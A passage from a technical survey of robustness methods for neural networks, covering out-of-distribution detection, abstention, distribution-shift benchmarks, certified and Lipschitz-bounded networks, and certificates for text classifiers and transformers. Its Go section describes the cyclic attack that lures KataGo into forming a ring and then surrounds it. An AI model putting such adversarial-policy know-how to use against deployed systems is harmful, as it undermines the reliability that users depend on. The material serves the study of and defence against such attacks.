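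CCU changes the network's confidence but not its ranking of the classes, so the top class can still flip anywhere. The low confidence makes the system safer only if something acts on it. The density models are also too crude to be much use on unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training data.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) presents GOOD, a method for limiting a network's confidence on pictures unrelated to its training classes. GOOD starts from the permitted range of each colour value and computes a range for every value in the network. For example, if a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through all the layers gives an upper limit on confidence, which training lowers for unrelated pictures. For one photograph of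 a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, the network's confidence provably stays below 22.7% even if every colour value changes by up to 0.01.

Bitterwolf and colleagues reported that GOOD lost almost no accuracy. A year later, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), the same three researchers described its 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as far below that of the best classifiers. They attributed the gap to the ranges becoming too wide in deep networks.

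Their replacement, ProoD, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate small network to estimate the probability $s$ that a picture is of a familiar kind. The system then reports $s\,q(y) + (1 - s)/K$, where $q(y)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$ and $K$ is the number of classes. If $s$ provably stays below 0.05 around some picture, confidence among ten classes can't exceed 14.5% there, whatever the classifier computes. The small network's last layer has only negative weights. Its ReLU units can't output less than zero, so when any of them grows without limit along a ray, $s$ falls to zero and confidence falls to $1/K$. This uses the sign constraint of monotonic networks to control behaviour far from the training data. Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss in accuracy or in ordinary detection of unfamiliar pictures.

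### Distance-aware networks

A picture can be far from both the decision boundary and the training data. Ordinary confidence reflects only the distance to the boundary. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that a network's uncertainty should reflect both distances.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, a method that replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction. The variance grows as the input to that layer moves away from the values that the training examples produced. SNGP needs only one run per input, unlike methods that average several networks.

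It works only if the earlier layers keep strange inputs apart from familiar ones, and an upper limit on $L$ does nothing to ensure this. A layer that maps every picture to the same point has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and the last layer would then treat static as a typical training picture. Distance-aware networks therefore need a lower limit on how far apart two outputs can be, as well as an upper one:

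$$L_1\|x - x'\| \le \|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L_2\|x - x'\|.$$

A function with this property, for some $L_1$ above 0, is called bi-Lipschitz. SNGP aims for it with residual layers of the form $x + g(x)$, where $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $c$ below 1. Adding $g(x)$ can change the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction $c$, so each layer multiplies distances by between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. With $c = 0.5$, ten layers could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its size or stretch it about 58 times. Like GloRo, SNGP relies on power iteration, which it uses to control $c$, so its distance bounds have the same weakness as GloRo's certificates.

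A network that reduces 3,072 colour values to, for example, 512 numbers can't keep the lower limit for all pictures, because a bi-Lipschitz function can't reduce the number of dimensions. The distances the limit would preserve are also pixel distances, which can be large even between two exposures of the same scene.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A Provable Control of Sensitivity of Neural Networks*, set both limits for the whole function instead of layer by layer. A small network defines a convex function $G(y)$, and the output for an input $x$ is

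$$\alpha x + \arg\max_y \left\{ \langle y, x\rangle - G(y) - \frac{\|y\|^2}{2\beta} \right\}.$$

If $G$ is zero, the best $y$ is $\beta x$, and the output is $(\alpha + \beta)x$. If $G$ curves very steeply, the best $y$ barely changes with $x$, and the output changes at a rate close to $\alpha$. In general, $L_1$ is at least $\alpha$ and $L_2$ is at most $\alpha + \beta$. When the task was to learn $y = 50x$, this design fitted it as soon as the permitted constant reached 50, while a network with a limit on each layer needed a constant of about 100. But this design has to solve an optimisation problem for every input. When the input is a single number, the output can only rise as the input rises, so a developer who needs a falling function has to add another layer.

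Distance-aware uncertainty is useful to the extent that it tracks errors. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested methods of this general kind, which estimate uncertainty in a single run, on gradually shifting inputs. The methods were good at recognising unfamiliar kinds of data but poorly calibrated under the gradual shift, meaning that their stated uncertainty did not match how often they were wrong. A system could correctly reject static and still be badly overconfident in light fog. Postels and colleagues concluded that this undermines the methods' practical use. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi report that their tighter limits can improve on earlier uncertainty estimates, but better control of $L_1$ and $L_2$ does not by itself make pixel distance a good guide to error.

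### Declining to answer

GloRo's option to abstain relied on a small $L$. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?*, study what abstention can achieve without a small $L$. They assume that a small change to a picture can move its features, the internal values just before the decision, by any distance. No classifier is safe if the attacker can also choose the direction freely, so they restrict the attacker to moving the features along a random line or, more generally, within a random flat subspace.

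A classifier that always answers still fails, since a long enough line will usually cross into a region assigned to another class. The remedy is to copy the label of the nearest training example in feature space if it lies within a threshold distance, and otherwise abstain. The attacker's line then causes an error only if it passes within that distance of an example of the wrong class. If one such example is ten times the threshold distance away, a random line passes close enough to it with a probability of 0.5% in three dimensions and about one in four billion in ten. With 50,000 such examples, the chance in ten dimensions is only about one in 80,000.

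The random direction is a strong assumption because real attacks follow the gradient. Balcan and colleagues relax it somewhat by letting the attacker choose any smooth probability distribution over directions. A low threshold lets fewer attacks through but makes the classifier decline many ordinary inputs, so the researchers set it using data.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the classifier choose every test input without restriction. They instead restrict the correct rule, which they assume belongs to a known class of rules with a bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line, for example, have a VC dimension of 2.

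A classifier must be able to abstain if it is to avoid errors on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the correct rule answers "yes" inside some interval, and the training examples are "yes" between 2 and 5 and "no" below 1 and above 6. The data don't determine the answer at 5.5, so if a classifier never abstains, an attacker who sends only inputs like this can make it wrong every time.

Declining every input whose label the training data don't settle would be too cautious, though. If all the training examples were "no", a tiny "yes" interval could still lie between any two of them, and the learner would have to decline almost everything. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that the learner therefore needs to see the test inputs, without their labels, before it answers. It can then look for a rule that agrees with its own on the training examples but disagrees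 on many of the test inputs, and decline the inputs on which the two rules disagree. In the example, if many test inputs fell in one gap between training examples, the learner could find a rule that labels that gap "yes", and it would decline those inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that their classifier answers few test inputs wrongly and declines few inputs drawn from the training distribution, but it may decline every unfamiliar input. The method needs a batch of test inputs, so it doesn't suit a system that has to react immediately. Large neural networks have such high VC dimensions that the guarantee would require an enormous number of examples. The method also relies on a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, and nobody has such a procedure for large networks.

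Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed a coarser method in 2023, in which the learner accepts or rejects the whole batch of test inputs. If it accepts, its error on the batch is low, and it must accept when the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. This approach allows fast algorithms for some simple rules, such as a flat boundary between two classes, when the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. But the learner can reject a batch that differs from the training data in some harmless way.

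All of these methods give a predictable default for unfamiliar inputs, such as equal probabilities, high variance or no answer, but none of them provides the right answer. Someone still has to decide what happens next. If a car's vision system outputs no label for a foggy road, braking may be safe in a side street but dangerous on a motorway, and whatever takes over has to work in fog.

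## Tests under distribution shift

The easiest way to test how well a network handles changed inputs is to corrupt an existing test set. CIFAR-10-C, for example, consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur, simulated weather or digital distortion added at five levels of severity. These changes are precisely defined, but real fog may affect a photograph differently from simulated fog.

Other tests use newly collected photographs. ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. People are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original, so harder pictures can't explain a drop in a network's accuracy there. A third kind of test uses images from a new domain, such as the paintings and sculptures of familiar objects in ImageNet-R. Some researchers train a network on several domains and test it on one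 they held back.

### Attack resistance and ordinary change

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Of these, 86 used methods meant to improve robustness, including adversarial training.

Networks that do better on the standard test usually do better on changed pictures too, which makes raw accuracy a poor measure of robustness. Suppose one network falls from 80% to 75% when the pictures change, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a trend line to 78 ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on changed pictures from accuracy on the standard test. They define a network's effective robustness as the amount by which it beats this prediction:

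$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed pictures and $\beta$ is the trend line.

Resistance to adversarial attacks did not predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (correlation −0.05), and resistance to artificial corruptions predicted it only weakly (0.24).

Adversarially trained networks did better on video. The test shows a network neighbouring frames that look alike to people, and counts only its worst answer. The adversarially trained networks beat the trend line by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, because the difference between neighbouring frames is the natural change most like a small attack. But adversarial training had also lowered their overall accuracy. Among ResNet-50 networks, the adversarially trained ones were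 still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary one.

On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network beat the trend line by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. So training against small changes can help with some large ones, but the ImageNetV2 results show that developers can't count on it.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network, trained on 300 million images, gained nothing. Comparisons with the trend line are also less reliable for networks trained on datasets other than ImageNet, because the line depends on a single standard test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023)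 fits separate lines for networks trained on ImageNet and on YFCC, another large dataset.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) later compared 55 ImageNet networks and found that, within a single architecture, resistance to attack trades off against robustness to natural change. Pre-training on more data again improved robustness to natural change.

The choice of test pictures can strongly affect such comparisons. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 do little better than chance on it, but among more accurate networks, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The severity of the shift matters too. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one network's advantage over another can disappear when the same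 kind of shift becomes only slightly stronger.

### Attacks on changed pictures

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked the changed pictures as well, to see whether accuracy under attack holds up when the data shift. They tested 706 networks on 23 changed datasets and against six kinds of attack not used in training.

The networks trained on CIFAR-10 to resist changes of up to 8/255 lost an average of 18 points of accuracy under attack when the data distribution shifted. They lost 30 points in fog, 32 when the contrast changed and 38 on artistic renditions. On ImageNet the average loss was 27 points. The table gives results for five of the CIFAR-10 networks, in percent.

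| Training method | Clean, standard pictures | Clean, changed pictures | Attacked, standard pictures | Attacked, changed pictures | Unfamiliar attacks on standard pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM (large version) | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| AS (two networks combined) | 95.2 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| HE | 85.1 | 66.9 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
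| FBF | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

Progress on the standard test partly carries over to changed pictures. The top network in the table kept 63% of its accuracy under attack when the pictures changed, and the bottom one kept 58%. Li and colleagues conclude that this progress brings diminishing returns under shift, because the best networks lose the most percentage points.

Some models did much worse than average. For example, HAT's accuracy under attack fell by 46 points on pictures with Gaussian noise, where the average fall was 9. Resistance to small pixel changes did not reliably predict resistance to other attacks, such as recolouring a picture or warping it slightly. HE ranked 70th on the standard test but third once Li and colleagues included changed data and unfamiliar attacks.

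If the trend across networks continues, existing methods will reach at most 43% accuracy under attack on distribution-shifted ImageNet images. Extra data, larger networks and newer architectures barely improved on the trend, but a few training methods looked promising. The 43% is extrapolated from existing methods, so a new method could exceed it.

### Certified networks on changed pictures

In 2022, Jiachen Sun and colleagues measured the certified accuracy of randomised smoothing on changed test sets. They found that smoothed classifiers were especially vulnerable to corruptions such as fog, which alter a picture gradually across broad areas. This is probably because the noise added in smoothing hides fine detail, so the classifier has to rely on the broad patterns of light and colour that fog changes.

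Recent papers on Lipschitz networks often report results only on standard test sets. Chiron and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet and suggested detecting out-of-distribution inputs as a possible next step. Kuang and colleagues write that a network's Lipschitz constant is related to its robustness out of distribution "at least in principle", but their experiments use only MNIST digits. Neither paper shows whether limiting $L$ helps under distribution shift.

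*Generalist++* (2025) reports 75.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with standard adversarial training and 77.8% with a new version that combines several separately trained learners. These accuracies are for corrupted images that were not adversarially attacked, and they are not certified.

Robust training may also make networks worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs, which a system needs to do before it can abstain on them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) found this effect in networks trained to resist input changes with a limit on the change in each colour value, while those trained with a limit on the Euclidean distance were about as good as ordinary networks.

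### Guarantees for a whole distribution

A certified radius is a guarantee about changes to one picture. Other guarantees limit how much the average loss or accuracy can worsen when the whole distribution of pictures shifts. They commonly measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance possible between paired pictures when each picture in the old distribution is paired with one in the new.

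Suppose partners always have the same correct label and the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between pictures. The loss on a new picture then exceeds the loss on its partner by at most $K$ times the distance between them, so the average loss over all pairs rises by at most $K$ times the Wasserstein distance.

Sinha and colleagues developed a more flexible certificate in 2018, as part of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a network to minimise the worst average loss over all distributions near the training distribution. They imagine an attacker who can move a picture $x$ to any $x'$ but pays a price $\gamma$ for each unit of squared distance. If the average squared distance between partners is at most $\rho$, then

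$$\text{average loss on new data} \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \text{average of } \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x') - \gamma\|x' - x\|^2\big],$$

where the average on the right is over the old data. The proof is short. Whatever partner $x'$ a picture has, the loss $\ell(x')$ is at most the maximum in the formula plus the price of the move, and the average price is at most $\gamma\rho$.

Finding the maximum is difficult. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds $H$, setting $\gamma$ above $H/2$ gives the bracket a single peak, which a computer can find reliably. But a steeply curved loss requires a large $\gamma$, so the term $\gamma\rho$ is small only if the distribution barely moves.

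In 2022, Kumar, Levine, Goldstein and Feizi derived a guarantee from randomised smoothing. Here, accuracy is the chance that the classifier is right on a single noisy copy of a picture. Moving a picture by $d$ changes this chance by at most $2\Phi(d/2\sigma) - 1$, because the two clouds of noisy copies overlap. This bound grows ever more slowly with $d$, so if the distribution moves by a Wasserstein distance $W$, overall accuracy falls by at most

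$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a shift of 0.14 can lower accuracy by at most 11 percentage points. But brightening every picture by 0.1 shifts the distribution by 5.5, and for a shift that large, the bound allows accuracy to fall almost to zero.

Kumar and colleagues deal with this by adding noise to a property such as brightness, hue or saturation instead of to the pixels. Suppose the system brightens or darkens each picture by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. If new pictures are 0.1 brighter on average, the same formula, with distance now measured in brightness, limits the loss of accuracy to 13 percentage points. This ignores pixels that reach the end of the colour scale. The guarantee covers a large and realistic change in brightness, but no other kind of change.

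Nobody can describe the difference between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 with a few such properties. The pixel distance between two collections of photographs is also hard to estimate. Even two samples from the same source appear far apart, because in thousands of dimensions few pictures in one sample have a close match in the other. A developer who receives new photographs therefore can't easily check whether a guarantee of this kind covers them.

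### When the right answer changes

Stability is harmful when the correct answer changes but the network's decision doesn't. Jacobsen and colleagues studied this failure in 2019 by looking for changes of any size that alter what a picture shows without changing the values in one of the network's internal layers.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that certified networks can fail in this way within their certified radius. They tested a network certified on 87% of the MNIST test set for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.4 is more than half the gap that Yang and colleagues found between the closest digits with different labels, so no classifier could certify all the digits correctly at that radius.

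Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 test digits to try to change which digit people saw, while keeping every pixel within 0.4 of its original value. For each one, a program looked for the closest example of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it as a guide. They also made alterations by hand. They counted an alteration as successful when at least 70% of the people shown the result agreed on a new label.

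| Alterations of up to 0.4 | People changed their answer | Certified network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 37% | 60% |
| By hand | 88% | 12% |

The two columns add up to almost exactly 100% in each row, as one would expect if the network kept its original answer nearly every time. Its certificate correctly guaranteed that the answer would stay the same, but on these inputs the answer should have changed. On the hand-made alterations, the network did no better than guessing.

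Less extreme networks had a milder version of this weakness. Even those trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more likely than undefended networks to miss a real change of digit.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could classify a new picture by finding its nearest labelled example.

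Current certificates on photographs are too small for this problem to matter much. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes an ImageNet picture by a distance of 19, while the largest radius any LipNeXt network was trained for is 1. Attack tests allow larger changes, and the problem has begun to appear in them, as Bartoldson and colleagues' unrecognisable pictures showed.

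### Misleading cues

A network can also rely on a feature that matches the training labels but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose all the wolves in a training set stand on snow and all the huskies on grass, and the snowy pictures are brighter by 0.2 in every colour value. A classifier can then separate the two perfectly using the sum of the colour values divided by $\sqrt{3072}$, a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

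If the decision boundary lies halfway, each picture is 0.1 away from it in brightness, or 5.5 in Euclidean distance, which is far beyond the usual certified radius. The classifier also labels every test picture from the same collection correctly. But it labels a husky on snow as a wolf, and correcting that mistake requires changing the picture by at least 5.5 in Euclidean distance.

Training for wide margins can favour a cue like the snow. Suppose the animals' faces differ by 0.2 in 90 colour values. Two pictures that differ only in this way are 1.9 apart, so a boundary based on the faces can be at most 0.95 from both. The snow allows a radius almost six times as large. A limit on $L$ discourages reliance on tiny cues, like the small number in Prach and Lampert's construction, but a network can still easily rely on a strong cue like snow. Tramèr and colleagues call such cues overly robust,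 and they found some in MNIST in their experiments.

Fixing this requires information about which cues are misleading. Training on photographs of huskies on snow would help, as would artificially replacing the backgrounds. Tramèr and colleagues argue that varying the training data in this way may reduce both excessive sensitivity and excessive insensitivity. One version of distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on whichever group of pictures the network classifies worst. If the developer makes huskies on snow a separate group, good performance on other pictures can no longer make up for errors on them. However, the developer has to know about the problem before defining the group.

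### A new architecture for Go

The board game Go offers a test of whether changing the architecture removes a failure in unusual positions. Players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a simple way to beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to detect the threat in time. This cyclic attack works even when KataGo searches ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer.

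KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Its developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. If so, a vision transformer might avoid the error because its attention layers can compare distant points directly.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained such a program from scratch through self-play. With enough search it reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. But an attacker trained against it won 78% of games, even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. The original attacker, which was trained only against KataGo and loses to human amateurs, also won 2.5% of games against a version of the program that searched less.

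Since both architectures have the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program whose only training opponent shares its weaknesses may rarely encounter the positions that would correct them.

Adding those positions to the training data helped only partly. KataGo's developer began to include cyclic positions in December 2022, and the program learned to beat the original attacker every time. Further training of the attacker then raised its success rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn. A new attacker still won 81% of games against the final program when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people found no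 harder to defend against than the original.

Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or a different architecture would fix the problem. They replaced one general-purpose architecture with another, and neither was designed to guarantee correct judgements about rings. A limit on $L$ would be a poor substitute for such a guarantee, because a single stone can decide whether a whole group lives or dies, and a good Go program has to react sharply to that stone.

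## Language models built with constraints

A good language model, like a good Go program, sometimes has to react sharply to a small change, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a page. Text also has no equivalent of the tiny changes that image certificates cover, such as a pixel becoming very slightly brighter. Even the smallest edit to a text changes a whole character, which can turn "now" into "not".

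A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It then computes with continuous quantities, so we can ask how fast its scores change as the vectors change. But someone typing a prompt can only swap one token's vector for another's, and the two are a fixed distance apart. A certified radius smaller than the smallest such distance doesn't cover any change of text.

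### The product inside attention

Today's language models are mostly transformers, whose attention layers let each token draw on the others. In the simplest case, each token is a single number $x_i$, and attention replaces it with a weighted average of all the tokens:

$$f_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

where $a$ is a learned weight. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the product $x_i x_j$ in the exponent leaves the slope without an upper limit.

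Suppose $a$ is 1 and the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. The first token's products are all zero, so it weights the three tokens equally and its output is their average, 0. If the first token rises to 0.1, its products become 0.01, 1 and −1. The weights shift to 25%, 66% and 9%, and the output rises to 5.8. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, raising the first to only 0.01 moves its output to 57.5. The exact slope at $x_i = 0$ is

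$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is their variance. Spreading the other tokens further apart makes the slope as large as one likes.

In a real model, the tokens can't spread without limit. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the possible inputs are finite in number and therefore bounded, so attention has a finite constant on them. But as Kim and colleagues stress, a finite constant can still be far too large to be useful. In the example it grows with the square of the spread. The range of the vectors that reach later layers is also hard to determine, because it depends on the weights of earlier layers.

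Kim and colleagues address this by basing the weights on distance, replacing $x_i x_j$ with $-(x_i - x_j)^2$. A token is at distance zero from itself, so it always gives itself much more weight than it gives distant tokens. With tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the first token gives the other two weights of about $e^{-100}$, and moving it by 0.1 moves its output by about 0.1. In the full version, each layer multiplies the vectors by a query matrix and a key matrix before comparing them, and the bound holds only if the two matrices are the same. The proved bound still grows with the length of the text. For Euclidean distance, it grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

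The change did not reduce accuracy much in a small test. Kim and colleagues trained transformers to predict English text one character at a time, with a fixed learning rate. The best standard model reached a loss of 1.017 with 8 layers, and the best distance-based one reached 1.008 with 12. Standard models with more than 10 layers failed to train. These experiments limited only the attention layers, so they don't give a certificate for the whole model.

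### Transformers trained under a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. They kept dot-product attention but controlled the size of its inputs.

Transformers are residual networks, so a layer whose correction $b(x)$ has a constant of 1 can itself have a constant of 2, and 24 such layers can multiply a change by almost 17 million. Instead of adding the correction to the input $x$, Newhouse and colleagues take a weighted average,

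$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,b(x),$$

where $N$ is now the number of layers. Its constant is at most 1 whenever that of $b$ is. They also shrink the products inside attention further than usual and divide its output by three. Attention then has a constant of at most 1, provided that no token vector has a root-mean-square (RMS) value above 1. They removed layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each token vector, because it greatly magnifies small differences when the numbers in a vector are almost equal.

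The training method keeps the weights within limits by capping every matrix's singular values after each step. One version, the soft cap, replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma - \alpha\sigma^3$ and then adds $\alpha$ times the cube of the result. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 shrinks by 2.7%, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. Matrix multiplication can apply the soft cap without the slow step of computing the singular values. The method relies on the Muon optimiser, whose updates have a known maximum size, so the cap can be made strong enough to offset any update.

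On the small task of predicting characters in held-out Shakespeare text, a transformer with a bound below 2 was correct 60% of the time. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a public baseline that may not have been well tuned.

Internet text was much harder. The next table gives results for models with 145 million parameters, along with an unconstrained baseline. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

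| Cap on singular values | Upper bound on $L$ | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| 8 (soft cap) | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |
| None (baseline) | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |

With a cap above 1, the token vectors can grow from layer to layer. Attention's Lipschitz constant can then exceed 1, and multiplying the constants across layers produces these enormous bounds. Matching the baseline also took four times as much training text.

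### What these bounds certify

Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by the largest RMS change in any token's vector. Each vector has an RMS value of at most 1, so replacing a token with one whose vector points in an unrelated direction changes the input by up to 1.4. If we generously assume that the bound also limits how fast each single score can change, the model with a bound of 10 needs a margin of at least $2 \times 10 \times 1.4 = 28$ to guarantee that the winning token stays the same after one such replacement. It would have to give that token more than a trillion times the runner-up's probability. Its loss of 5.05 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.6% for the correct token, so its margin will hardly ever be that large.

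In the model with a bound of $10^{264}$, a margin of 28 certifies a radius of about $10^{-263}$. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $10^{-45}$. Any change of wording is far larger than the certified radius, so the certificate guarantees only that the same text gets the same scores.

The model may be far less steep than the bound allows, because the bound assumes the worst case in every layer at once. The largest internal value found in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, and Newhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be very loose. They tested resistance to attacks on small image networks, where a network with a bound of 15.2 resisted better than one with a bound of 7,618.8 at the same clean accuracy. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the constrained language models resist attacks better.

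### Later work on Lipschitz transformers

Furuya and colleagues redesigned attention so that a transformer's sensitivity is at most 1 to the token being processed and at most any chosen $C$ to its context. They prove that, on any bounded region and for text of any length, these transformers can still approximate every single-score function within the same limits as closely as desired, so the obstacle isn't a lack of suitable functions.

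They treat the context as a distribution of token vectors and measure changes to it with the Wasserstein distance. If one token in a context of 1,000 changes by 1.4, the context moves by at most 0.0014, and with $C = 10$ the score can change by at most 0.014. So with a small $C$, a one-word trigger in a long context would have very little effect, but so would a "not" that ought to reverse the answer.

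The theorem covers only one score, while a language model computes one for every token in its vocabulary. The permitted step in each attention layer depends on the range of vectors that reach it, which Furuya and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. They did not train a model, but they cite an anonymous 2026 submission that constructs attention with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for texts of any length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

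### Counting edits

Certificates can instead measure distance on the text itself. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Cat" and "cart" are 1 apart. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents text classifiers with a proved limit on how much the margin can change per edit. If the margin is $m$ and the limit is $G$, the decision is guaranteed not to change for up to $m/G$ edits, rounded down.

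The network gives each character a vector, runs a convolution over short stretches of text, sums the results over all positions and computes the scores from that sum. One edit adds, removes or replaces one vector, and the largest possible size of that change is easy to calculate. The convolution and the last layer can each enlarge the change by at most a known factor, and multiplying these factors gives $G$. An insertion also moves every later character along by one place, but this shift doesn't change the sum. Dividing each layer's output by its factor brings $G$ down to at most 1, so a margin of 2.3 certifies two edits.

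The networks are tiny, with a single convolutional layer each and 150,000 weights for most of the datasets. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested them on 1,000 texts per dataset, or 50 for Fake-News. For each dataset, the table shows whichever of three versions had the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

| Dataset | Clean | Attacked, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Attacked, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
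|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics of news stories) | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

The limit on $G$ greatly reduces accuracy. In a separate comparison on SST-2, networks of the same kind reached 86% to 89% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 63% to 67% with the constraint, where always giving the same answer scores 55.7%. Penalising $G$ during training didn't help, because the networks either became almost constant or had almost no certified decisions.

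Because text is discrete, stability under a single edit can also be proved by running the classifier on every possible edited text. One edit to an AG-News text produces at most 85,686 different texts, and checking them all took about 29 seconds per original text. This exhaustive check needs no constraint on the network, and it proved that 62.1% of the decisions were correct and stable, compared with 38.8% for the Lipschitz certificate. With two edits, however, the number of texts to check runs into billions, while the Lipschitz certificate still takes about a hundredth of a second.

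Abad Rocamora and colleagues list several obstacles to extending the edit certificate to a modern language model. Changing one character can alter how the text splits into tokens. Transformers that read single characters do poorly at classification, and attention has no global constant to put into the formula. Luo and colleagues describe a variant that counts changed tokens, which avoids the first obstacle but not the last.

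Two edits are also very few compared with what an attacker can do. Adding a 20-character phrase to a prompt takes 20 edits.

### A partly monotonic model

In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) tried monotonicity instead. They wanted to ensure that strengthening a warning or safety instruction would never weaken its representation inside the model. They modified T5-small, a transformer with about 60 million parameters, and trained it to summarise news articles.

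Between its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers that process each token's vector $h$ separately. Cooper and colleagues replaced these with

$$F(h) = h + A^{+} g(Ah).$$

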